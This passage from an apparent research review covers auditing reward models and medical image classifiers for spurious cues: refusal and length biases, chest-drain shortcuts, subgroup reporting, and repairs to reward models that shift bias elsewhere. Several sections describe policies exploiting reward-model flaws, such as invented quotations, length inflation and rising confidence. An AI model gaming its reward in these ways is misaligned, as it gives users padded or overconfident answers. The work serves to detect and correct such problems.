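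The features predicted annotators' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. Their improvement over chance (0.5) was about two-thirds of the reward model's. Cues that the features missed may account for some of the difference. At least one active feature matched the annotator's written reason in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for randomly chosen inactive features.

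These are correlations, so they do not show that a feature caused annotators' choices or that a reward model will rely on it. For refusals, the researchers also reversed the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 was 46.2 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model and 25 percent for guessing, and its other results barely changed. A fairly small set of labels had evidently made the original reward model favour unsafe answers.

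The method needs only embeddings, a small autoencoder and a language model to name a few dozen features. But embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers. They also embedded the responses without the prompts. The features could therefore easily miss sycophancy, which depends on whether the response agrees with the user.

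### From the data to the model

A cue can predict labels in a dataset without affecting a model trained on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a search that tests for this in text classifiers. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Checking a pattern on every example then takes almost no computation.

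The search keeps a pattern only if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in another. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often for examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If so, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the meaning hasn't changed. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly after the edit, the pattern is counted as a cue the classifier uses.

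Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search selected ten patterns from the data, including words shared between the sentences and negation in the second one. BERT used nine, while RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used six. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of a particular label were ten times as high, but neither model relied on this pattern.

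In two sentiment datasets, the search found 13 strongly predictive patterns that were common enough to test. Removing them had no significant effect on BERT's predictions, though a search based only on statistics would have reported all 13 as possible cues.

As is usual with such edits, they can change more than the pattern. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. When several patterns occurred together, GPT-4o usually removed them all, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern.

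Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2, but only the part that examines data. In the safety questions, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted the preferred response. In another group of questions, length and formatting were associated with the rejected response, and in the factual questions, section headers helped predict the label. They describe these patterns as known biases of reward models, but they did not test a reward model, so the results only describe the benchmark. Some of the patterns may be legitimate, since refusing can be the right answer to a dangerous request.

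An auditor could complete the test by scoring the responses again with each pattern removed. Flattery and a confident tone are harder to write as code than length thresholds or header counts, so this search would miss them unless they came with a recognisable phrase.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Reward models can also have preferences that did not come from their preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that some differences in the values of ten leading open reward models came from the pretrained language models they were built on. A search of the preference data would not find such a bias.

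One way to look for unnamed cues is to score every possible answer to a question, which is feasible if the answers are short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This took about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma.

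The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. One model ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. Another ranked "freedom" first and mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" in the second model.

The researchers compared the models' rankings with those from a website where visitors choose between pairs of concepts. Among more than 7,000 concepts, "Black people" ranked about 200th on the website, while its average rank across the reward models was 6,591. The site's visitors are not a representative sample, but the gap is large. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in rejected responses in the training data, much as sustainability did in Community Alignment.

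The reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. Common words are more often positive, which could explain this, so the researchers controlled for sentiment. The effect remained significant in five of the ten models when the question asked for the "greatest thing" and in eight when it asked for the worst.

This search covers its narrow range completely and does not depend on a language model's proposals, rewrites or judgement. But one-word answers have no formatting and are too short to reveal whether a reward model prefers length or hedging. Movva and colleagues also question whether the rankings reveal much about ordinary prompts.

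For longer answers, Christian and colleagues repeatedly swapped tokens, using gradients to push the score up or down. The highest-scoring results were often ungrammatical strings with emojis and stray asterisks. A policy that the KL penalty keeps close to its reference may never write anything like them. Wang and colleagues raise the same doubt about some of their own findings, because a cue that never appears in a policy's responses cannot raise its reward. Searching with a policy trained to find high-scoring bad responses would partly avoid this problem, since a policy can produce the responses it finds.

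## Stratified evaluation and testing on outside data

Stratified evaluation compares a model's performance across groups of ordinary test cases. A model that relies on a cue should do worse where the cue is absent or misleading, although it may also do worse there for unrelated reasons. Testing on outside data makes the same kind of comparison, with all the cases from another hospital or dataset as the group.

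### The chest-drain case

Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a public classifier trained on an NIH dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether they showed a drain. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

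The overall AUC was 0.87, about what earlier researchers had reported for this kind of classifier, so it gave no hint of a problem. If both groups share the same pneumothorax-free comparison images, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

overall AUC = w × AUC(with drain) + (1 − w) × AUC(without drain)

where w is the share of pneumothorax cases with a drain. The researchers found drains in 80 percent of cases, so the easier group dominated the average. With that share the formula gives 0.91 instead of 0.87, so the published figures cannot all describe the same comparison. The gap between the two groups does not depend on the share.

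The patients without a drain most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and patients with a drain were already being treated. A hospital that chose this classifier for its overall score would have got its weakest performance on the most urgent cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for subgroups like this, which the labels do not distinguish. A specialist can list likely subgroups and label the test set accordingly, but this finds only the subgroups on the list. Looking through errors, as the radiologist did here, does not require a list, but rare subgroups are easy to overlook.

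The researchers also tried a clustering algorithm, which groups cases that look similar in the model's internal features. Among the pneumothorax cases, 84 percent of those in a cluster with few errors had drains, compared with 17 percent of those in a cluster with many errors. On a dataset of bone X-rays, the same procedure barely separated the subgroups that a radiologist had identified.

### Finding weak subgroups without labels

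Clustering of this kind is now called slice discovery. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, developed a version for chest X-rays that works as follows:

1. It takes each image's representation from the layer just before the classifier's output.
2. A small extra layer compresses the representation to 128 numbers. The researchers trained this layer to predict the diagnosis, so that it would keep the information the classifier uses.
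3. A clustering algorithm groups the images, with diseased and disease-free patients kept apart so that each cluster contains only one kind of error.
4. The method ranks the clusters by Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise.

A small cluster can score badly by chance, so the researchers resampled the images in each cluster to get a range of plausible scores. Higher scores were worse, and the cluster they picked as the worst was the one whose range had the highest lower end.

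For pneumothorax, the best and worst clusters contained different shares of chest drains. The classifiers also gave images with drains higher probabilities of pneumothorax, whether or not the patient had the condition. This suggested an explanation for why chest X-ray classifiers in earlier studies had performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. One team had suspected breast shadows but found that they were not the cause.

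In CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, about half of the men and half of the women with pneumothorax had a drain. Among patients without pneumothorax, 23.0 percent of men and 14.7 percent of women had one, so a classifier that relied on drains would raise more false alarms for men. On an ordinary CheXpert test set, AUC differed significantly between the sexes. The difference was no longer significant when Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of drains.

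That result supports the explanation but does not exclude others. Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, so a small remaining difference could have gone undetected. The best and worst clusters in the NIH data also differed in the patients' other diseases, which the researchers did not investigate further. Drain labels are also uncertain. The ones used here marked drains in 49.5 percent of men and 42.8 percent of women with pneumothorax in the NIH data, far below the 80 percent in Oakden-Rayner's test set.

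The same procedure turned up a cue that nobody had reported for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Looking through the best and worst clusters, the researchers noticed wires from heart monitors. They labelled 100 images from each cluster to check:

| Patients | Worst cluster: images with wires | Best cluster: images with wires |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

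A classifier that treated the wires as a sign of disease would produce this pattern. Checking took only 400 labels because the researchers knew from the clusters where to look. Nobody edited the wires out of the images, so the evidence is only a correlation. The kind of edit Weng's team used on pacemakers would directly test whether the classifier relies on the wires.

Slice discovery also depends on someone recognising what the images in a cluster have in common, which is hard if the common feature is a slight difference in contrast. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to its task, so the network's representation may not separate the images that such variation makes harder to classify. This matters less for finding spurious cues than for finding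 weaknesses in general, because a cue that changes the prediction must leave some trace in the representation.

### Other causes of a gap

A model may do worse on a subgroup because its cases are harder. The hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues passed Badgeley's matching test, but Oakden-Rayner's team still found subgroups where it did worse. The model detected 98.1 percent of fractures overall, 90.0 percent of subtle ones and 91.1 percent of a less common type. A model can miss subtle fractures without relying on a spurious cue.

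Bad labels can have the same effect. On the bone X-rays, a classifier trained to separate normal from abnormal images had an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease. The dataset labeled only 60 percent of the images with joint disease as abnormal, so the classifier had learned from many wrong labels.

Groups of patients can also differ in which diseases they have. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with this by sampling the same combinations of finding and label for every demographic group. Like Badgeley's matching, this removes only recorded differences.

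Conversely, a small or steady gap does not prove that a model ignores a cue, as Xing's team showed in their experiment with X-ray views.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Age is difficult to audit because a classifier may be right to use it. Many diseases are more common in older people. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore count the use of an attribute as shortcut learning only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

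Their test, called ShorT, varies how much information about age a model contains and checks whether its fairness changes too. The researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs and gave each one a second output that predicted the patient's age. They strengthened or reversed the training signal from that second output to make the shared part of the network encode age more or less strongly. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, 125 in total.

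To measure the encoding, they froze each network and trained a simple predictor of age on its internal features. A network built to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years, and guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years. The predictor trained on an ordinary fluid classifier's features had an error of 11.9 years.

They measured unfairness by estimating how the classifier's error rates changed with age, separately for patients with and without the disease. They then calculated the correlation between unfairness and the error in predicting age. A negative correlation means that models with less information about age were fairer, which is the sign of shortcut learning. They repeated the test on datasets in which they had strengthened or removed the association between age and disease.

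| Training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without fluid | AUC | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | Approximately none | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The test responded to the bias as it should. The AUC was highest for the biased data, so an ordinary evaluation would have ranked the least fair models first.

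The results also show why an auditor should measure more than what a model encodes. Among models that encoded age about equally strongly, the average disparity in performance across a ten-year age difference was 1.6 percent with balanced training data and 47 percent with biased data.

Brown and colleagues then applied ShorT to a classifier of skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the classifier encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Varying how strongly the classifier encoded age did not significantly change fairness, so they concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause. But the correlation between age encoding and fairness was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 that they counted as shortcut learning in the original chest X-ray data, so the acne result is better treated as inconclusive.

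ShorT requires labels for the attribute and the ability to retrain the model many times. It tests a training method more than a single finished model, and it detects a shortcut without measuring how large its effect is. But the retraining can also produce better models. When the researchers tested a classifier that detects enlarged hearts for reliance on race, they found a shortcut, and some of the models trained for the test were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

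### Whether corrections hold at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked whether a correction made with one hospital's data would still work elsewhere. They trained 3,456 classifiers on chest X-rays from Boston, then tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The classifiers covered four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. Some methods gave more weight to under-represented groups, and others removed demographic information from the network's representation.

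On the Boston data, ordinary classifiers for enlarged hearts missed the condition at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some corrected classifiers closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC. However, across the models for detecting normal X-rays, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

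A classifier's overall performance in Boston was a good guide to its performance on the outside data, but its fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between fairness across age groups in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting pneumothorax, with fairness measured across combined groups of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the classifiers that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair outside it. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had negative correlations and three had only weak positive ones.

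For example, one classifier trained on CheXpert to recognise normal X-rays wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate on that dataset. On the Boston data, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men. No one could have predicted from a test on CheXpert that the rate would rise so much more for women.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a model when only the original hospital's data are available. Across 42 test settings, choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap was worse on average than choosing the one that encoded the least demographic information. Brown's team found that encoding is a poor guide to fairness, but it was comparing models trained on datasets with different biases. Among models trained on the same data, which Yang's team compared, stronger encoding tended to accompany larger gaps. An auditor who has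 no comparable versions of a model cannot use either result to judge whether its level of encoding is harmful.

### Counting votes between detection methods

Since each method has blind spots, an auditor might run several and trust the cues on which they agree. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present a software package that does this with more than 20 methods. They tested 13 that need only a model's internal representations, the labels and an attribute such as sex. The methods include clustering, fairness measures and simple classifiers trained to predict the attribute.

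The researchers first generated artificial representations with a planted difference between two groups. Only 12 methods could run on these data. Five of them flagged the weakest difference and eight flagged the strong ones. But three methods also flagged every dataset with no planted difference. Requiring at least seven methods to flag a dataset eliminated these false alarms, although it would also have missed the weakest difference.

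On real chest X-rays, three of the 13 methods inflated the detection counts because they always raise an alarm. In the CheXpert data, between six and eight of the 13 methods detected sex in each of seven networks, but only three to five of the remaining ten did when those three were excluded. In the Boston data, five of the 13 methods flagged age and race, compared with two of the remaining ten.

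Cajas and colleagues name five methods that raised alarms across many of the clinical tests. Three of them always raise alarms. A fourth also flagged every empty artificial dataset when the representations had 512 numbers, and at least one of the chest X-ray networks used 768, so the remaining clustering method may be the only informative one. An auditor who counts how many methods raise alarms needs to know how many would do so for a model without the cue.

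Disagreement between methods can be informative. Simple classifiers could predict sex but not race from the chest X-ray representations, while other methods detected both. The researchers suggest that the networks encode race in a more complicated form, in which case an audit that used only simple classifiers would miss it. They also caution that these methods do not show whether a network relies on what it encodes.

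### What approved medical products report

Developers of medical AI seldom publish the results needed for a stratified evaluation. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products on outside patients. Only 77 (14 percent) reported both performance and the number of patients for subgroups by sex, age or race. Neither more recent studies nor manufacturer-funded studies were significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

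Regulators' public records have similar gaps. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by August 2024. Of these, 505 came with a clinical performance study. Among those 505, 28.7 percent had information on subgroups by sex and 23.2 percent by age.

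*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the official product information for 20 radiology products approved in Japan. None gave results by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital, and three gave results by scanner manufacturer. One of those three, which looks for lung nodules, had a sensitivity of 65 to 69 percent on every make of scanner, but its false alarms ranged from 1.3 per patient on one make to 2.9 on another. This difference can't be seen in its overall figure of 1.8.

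Walston and colleagues give a formula for how bad an unreported result could be:

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

Here S is the overall score and x is the subgroup's share of the cases. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every error falls in that subgroup. Across studies of one chest X-ray product, sensitivity averaged 84 percent and women made up 47 percent of patients, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66 percent. For a group that makes up 14 percent of patients, sensitivity could be zero. The real figures are probably much better, but readers cannot confirm that from the published averages.

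*Clinical AI in Radiology* describes a review of 83 studies in which almost half of the models tested on outside data lost at least a moderate amount of accuracy, and nearly a quarter lost a great deal.

The FDA addressed both problems in draft guidance in January 2025. The draft recommends that a product's labelling explain its performance across important subgroups, including those defined by patient characteristics, geographic site and data-collection equipment. According to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, it also recommends planning the subgroup analysis in advance and testing on data from sites that did not supply the training data. The recommendations are not binding. The final version is on the B-list of an FDA agenda for planned guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI guidance was among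 the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### Accuracy by length and style in reward models

An auditor can stratify a reward model's test set by how the two responses in each pair differ. To check for length bias, the auditor groups the pairs by whether the better response is longer than the other, shorter or about the same length. A model that favours longer responses will be most accurate when the better response is longer. Its accuracy on pairs of similar length shows how well it does without the cue. The DeBERTa reward model in Fein's mathematics test did no better than guessing on such pairs.

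Suppose a reward model scores the better response 1 point higher in half of all pairs and 0.2 points higher in the other half, then adds 0.5 points to whichever response is longer. The model is always right when the better response is longer, but when it is shorter, the bonus outweighs the 0.2-point lead and accuracy falls to 50 percent. If the better response is longer in 80 percent of the test pairs, overall accuracy is still 90 percent. By Walston's formula, 50 percent is also the lowest accuracy possible in a group that makes up a fifth of the data when overall accuracy is 90 percent.

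This comparison is more informative than the difference in average scores between long and short responses because it accounts for which response is better. It still cannot prove that length is the cause. A reward model with no length bonus would produce the same accuracies if the pairs with a shorter correct answer were harder, perhaps because the mistakes in the longer answers were hard to spot.

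RM-Bench avoids much of this problem by matching content across styles. Each correct and incorrect response comes in a short version, a longer plain-text version, and a longer version with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. The correct response has the more elaborate style in three of them, the same style in three, and the less elaborate style in three. All three groups use the same questions and underlying answers, so a gap between them is much less likely to come from a difference in difficulty.

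In Shinoda's tests on this benchmark, FsfairX's accuracy was 38 points higher when the correct response was the more elaborate one. That gap is better evidence of a style bias than the model's 20-point gap between groups split by exclamation marks on the original RewardBench, because those groups contained different questions. How well the responses match still depends on the quality of the rewriting, as in any counterfactual pair.

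reWordBench applies the same idea to changes that should not affect which response is better, such as added punctuation or irrelevant text. Comparing a reward model's accuracy before and after each type of change makes every pair its own control. The breakdown by type is also more useful than an average for finding a cue, because a fall in accuracy after one change points to something specific that an auditor can test further.

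### Accuracy by topic

RewardBench 2 groups its questions by what they test, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Separate scores for each group can reveal a failure that an average would obscure. For example, the reward model that Movva's team trained on Chatbot Arena data scored worse than chance on safety.

A high score on one topic is harder to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic refusals almost perfectly predict the preferred response in the same safety questions, so a reward model that favoured every apology would do very well on them, much as the pneumothorax classifier did well on patients with drains. To detect this, an auditor would need a second group of questions in which the cue misleads, such as harmless questions that sound dangerous and deserve a direct answer.

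Dividing a benchmark by topic, length and style at the same time soon produces groups too small to measure. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of independent pairs. For an accuracy of 80 percent and a margin of 5 points, a group needs about 246 pairs. If only a tenth of the pairs belong to that group, the auditor needs about 2,460 in total. Medical studies run into the same limit. Walston and colleagues estimate that 14 of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis detectors may have been too small to compare men with women.

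### Adapting slice discovery and ShorT

Slice discovery works for reward models with a small change. For each pair, an auditor can convert the difference in scores into the predicted probability that the better response wins, then calculate the Brier score. Clustering the pairs by the reward model's internal representations of them would then show where the model does worst. A language model could propose what the pairs in a cluster have in common, since people can't spot a shared feature in text at a glance, as they can when scanning a page of X-rays for wires.

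The labels are a more serious obstacle. In the chest-drain case, the missed patients had pneumothorax labels, so the classifier's failures counted as errors. In preference data, annotators may have favoured flattery. If a reward model learned to reward flattery too, its scores would match their labels and slice discovery would find no errors. The method therefore works best where someone can check the answers independently, as in mathematics, programming and factual questions. It is weakest for tone and agreement, where preference labels are often the only labels.

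ShorT's treatment of age suits response length well, because length is also partly relevant to what the model should judge. A developer could add an output that predicts response length to several copies of a reward model, vary how strongly each copy encodes length, and measure the gap between accuracy on pairs where the correct answer is longer and accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. If the gap shrinks as the copies encode less length information, and overall accuracy doesn't fall, the reward model was probably using length as a shortcut. If overall accuracy falls considerably, some of that information was useful. Training 125 copies of a large reward model would be expensive, so a developer might have to use a smaller model or far fewer settings, which would make the correlation between length encoding and the accuracy gap less certain.

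### What can stand in for a second hospital

Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons from its own preference dataset is like testing a medical model on new patients from the training hospital. It is unlikely to reveal a spurious cue the way the external tests by Zech and DeGrave did. A developer can create the equivalent of a second hospital by changing who labels the responses, where the prompts come from, or which language models write the responses.

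Other annotators may not share the preferences that created a cue. Chatbot Arena's voters, for example, preferred responses that affirm invalid moral or interpersonal claims, but Community Alignment's annotators did not. A reward model that had learned this preference from Chatbot Arena's votes should lose accuracy on Community Alignment's labels. Part of the loss could reflect a reasonable difference in values, so a developer would still have to decide whose judgement the score should represent. Expert labels or checkable answers make that decision easier.

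Testing on new prompts can reveal cues that affect a reward model's scores only for some requests. For example, Skywork-V2-8B gives higher scores to how-to guides that use lists. A test set with few how-to questions would have missed this effect, just as data from a hospital with few portable scans would reveal little about how a classifier handles them.

If a stronger model wrote most of the preferred responses in the training data, a reward model could learn to recognise that model's writing style. Responses from other language models break the link between that style and quality. A developer could test the reward model on pairs in which both responses come from the same language model, or in which the stronger model gave the worse answer. Reporting accuracy separately for each source would show whether the reward model does well only on familiar styles.

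Related examples also have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. In *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers*, Kline, Kitamura and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to keep all of a patient's images together. For preference data, the equivalent is to keep all the responses to a prompt together, since a single ranking can produce many closely related pairs. To test on new annotators, a developer would have to keep each annotator's judgements together as well.

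One outside dataset is not enough to confirm a correction. Yang's results varied so much between tasks and attributes that success in one setting was weak evidence of success in another. A length correction could similarly work for one group of annotators and overcorrect for another. Even testing on several datasets can miss a spurious cue if they all share it. If annotators everywhere prefer confident answers, a reward model that favours confidence will pass every test that uses their labels. A classifier that recognises portable scans can pass external validation in the same way.

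Responses from other language models are also an imperfect substitute for those of the policy that developers plan to train. Those models were not optimised against this reward model, so their responses may rarely contain the cues it rewards most.

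## What happens when a policy is trained against an audited reward model

After developers optimise a policy against the reward model, the policy's responses form the policy-induced distribution. A cue that is rare in the audit distribution may be common in these responses, and a cue that the audit measured clearly may never appear in them.

### How optimisation changes the responses

Because the optimal policy weights each response by e^(r/β), optimisation can make a rare cue common. Suppose one in 1,000 responses from the reference policy contains an invented quotation, which adds 1 point to the score, and all responses otherwise score the same. When β is 0.5, the optimal policy puts an invented quotation in 0.7 percent of its responses. When β is 0.1, it does so in 96 percent. An auditor who read 500 responses from the reference policy would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no invented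 quotation.

The same calculation shows why a policy may never exploit a cue. If the reference policy puts triple spaces in one response in a billion, a bonus of 1 point raises the rate to only about two in 100,000 when β is 0.1. In an actual training run, a policy learns from the responses it samples, so it might never produce triple spaces.

According to *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), the reward model learns from ordinary reference data, but its errors affect the policy in proportion to the exponential weights. An error on a rare kind of response can therefore matter more than many errors on common ones.

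*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a remedy for this mismatch. A reward model usually learns from the starting policy's responses, then scores a policy whose responses grow less like them as training continues. The researchers retrained the reward model at intervals, giving more weight to examples that the current policy was more likely to write. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, which suggests that the mismatch had been making results worse.

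In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the growing cue was length. Training Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, increased the model's average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified algorithm achieved comparable or better quality with 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra text was unnecessary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces another case to a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly.

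### Removing one feature from a score

A developer who learns that a reward model favours length will probably try to remove the preference. Lamparth and colleagues studied how the developer could tell whether the repair had worked. They begin with the reward model's linear reliance on a list of features:

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ r]

Here Φ is the list of feature values for a response, such as its length and its confidence, r is the score, and the averages are over the audit distribution. The result g contains one coefficient per feature, the same ones that a linear regression of the score on the features would give. The simplest repair subtracts the term for the unwanted feature:

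repaired score = r − g(length) × length

On the audit data, the repaired score has no linear reliance on length, and the coefficients of the other features stay the same. Both results follow from the algebra, so a developer who checks the repair on the same data will always find that it succeeded.

The policy's behaviour is less predictable because features tend to be correlated. Suppose a reward model's score is length + confidence + accuracy, and only accuracy matters. Each feature is normally distributed in the reference policy's responses, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Length correlates at −0.5 with confidence, because longer answers hedge more, and at 0.25 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

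When β is 1, the optimal policy's average for length is the sum of each feature's coefficient times that feature's correlation with length. The other two averages are calculated the same way.

| Average for the optimal policy | Original score | After removing length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Confidence | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 1 |

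The repair makes the answers shorter, as the developer wanted. It also doubles confidence, even though the coefficient on confidence is still 1. The reward for length had limited confidence by favouring longer answers that hedged. Accuracy falls because longer answers were also slightly more accurate.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: the repair removes one bias, and the policy exploits another feature more strongly instead.

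### Four outcomes that look the same in an audit

The same repair has different effects when the correlations differ. The rows of the table below use the same reward model, repair and audit data but different reference policies, whose responses contain different correlations.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
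|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, but with a shifted bias |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any score computed on the audit data is the same in all four rows. Lamparth and colleagues use four reference policies much like these to prove that no such score can reliably distinguish the four outcomes. The result covers accuracy on preference pairs, accuracy adjusted for style, and the headline scores of RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. It holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the audit.

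The theorem concerns certifying a repair, not detecting a cue. In every row, an auditor could correctly find that length adds 1 point per standard deviation, and a well-made counterfactual pair would show the same. But the auditor could not tell from the audit data whether removing the preference would improve the policy. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that repairs usually fail.

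The proof depends on the audit data coming from a different source than the reference policy. If the audit uses the reference policy's own responses and the auditor knows β, weighting each response by e^(r/β) gives an estimate of how the optimal policy would behave. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy often produces responses that the reference policy rarely produces. In the example of invented quotations, about ten of 10,000 reference responses would contain the cue, and when β is 0.1 those ten would make up 96 percent of the total weight.

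Lamparth and colleagues also point out that removing a feature can change how widely the scores spread, which has the same effect as changing β. In one of their numerical examples, the spread grows by 26 percent because the removed feature had been partly cancelling the others. Measuring accuracy on pairs cannot detect such a change.

The other problem is that the size of the correction depends on the audit data. In a simulation where a feature had a curved effect on the score, changing only the feature's average in the audit data reversed the sign of the estimated coefficient, and a repair that had raised true reward now lowered it.

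### A length penalty that made a model more confident

To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models that Fein's team tested. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in the response, and trained with four random seeds at each penalty.

They tested the trained models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the models answer in their own words, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also asked the models how confident they were in their answers. In the table, AUC measures how well stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

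| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes. The repair would have looked successful to a developer who checked only length and MMLU.

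It is less clear that the extra confidence caused the loss of accuracy, because confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell a lot. Shorter responses may also have given the model less room to work out the right answer. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

The runs without a length penalty also showed no sign that the policy exploited a known bias. In Fein's tests, Skywork-Llama-8B strongly penalised hedging, yet 600 steps of training against it did not raise the policy's stated confidence. Stated confidence rose only after the researchers penalised length. Stated confidence differs from hedging within an answer, so this measure may have missed other changes in the policy.

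Sycophancy did not change significantly either, although the researchers had found a link between sycophancy and length. They examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and other users judged them to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the post, responses that sided with the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, but a policy will not necessarily exploit such a correlation.

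### What published repairs report

Lamparth and colleagues then re-tested two published repairs on five reward models, using best-of-N selection instead of reinforcement learning. One repair fits a smooth curve to the relationship between score and length and subtracts it from the score. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

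That figure made the repair look successful because it pools responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation after the repair was negative for the four newer reward models, and for three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five models ended up favouring longer responses, and the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 percentage points in one case.

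The researchers also surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases from preference learning. None reported enough evidence to certify a successful repair:

- In five, true reward fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence came from the re-tests.
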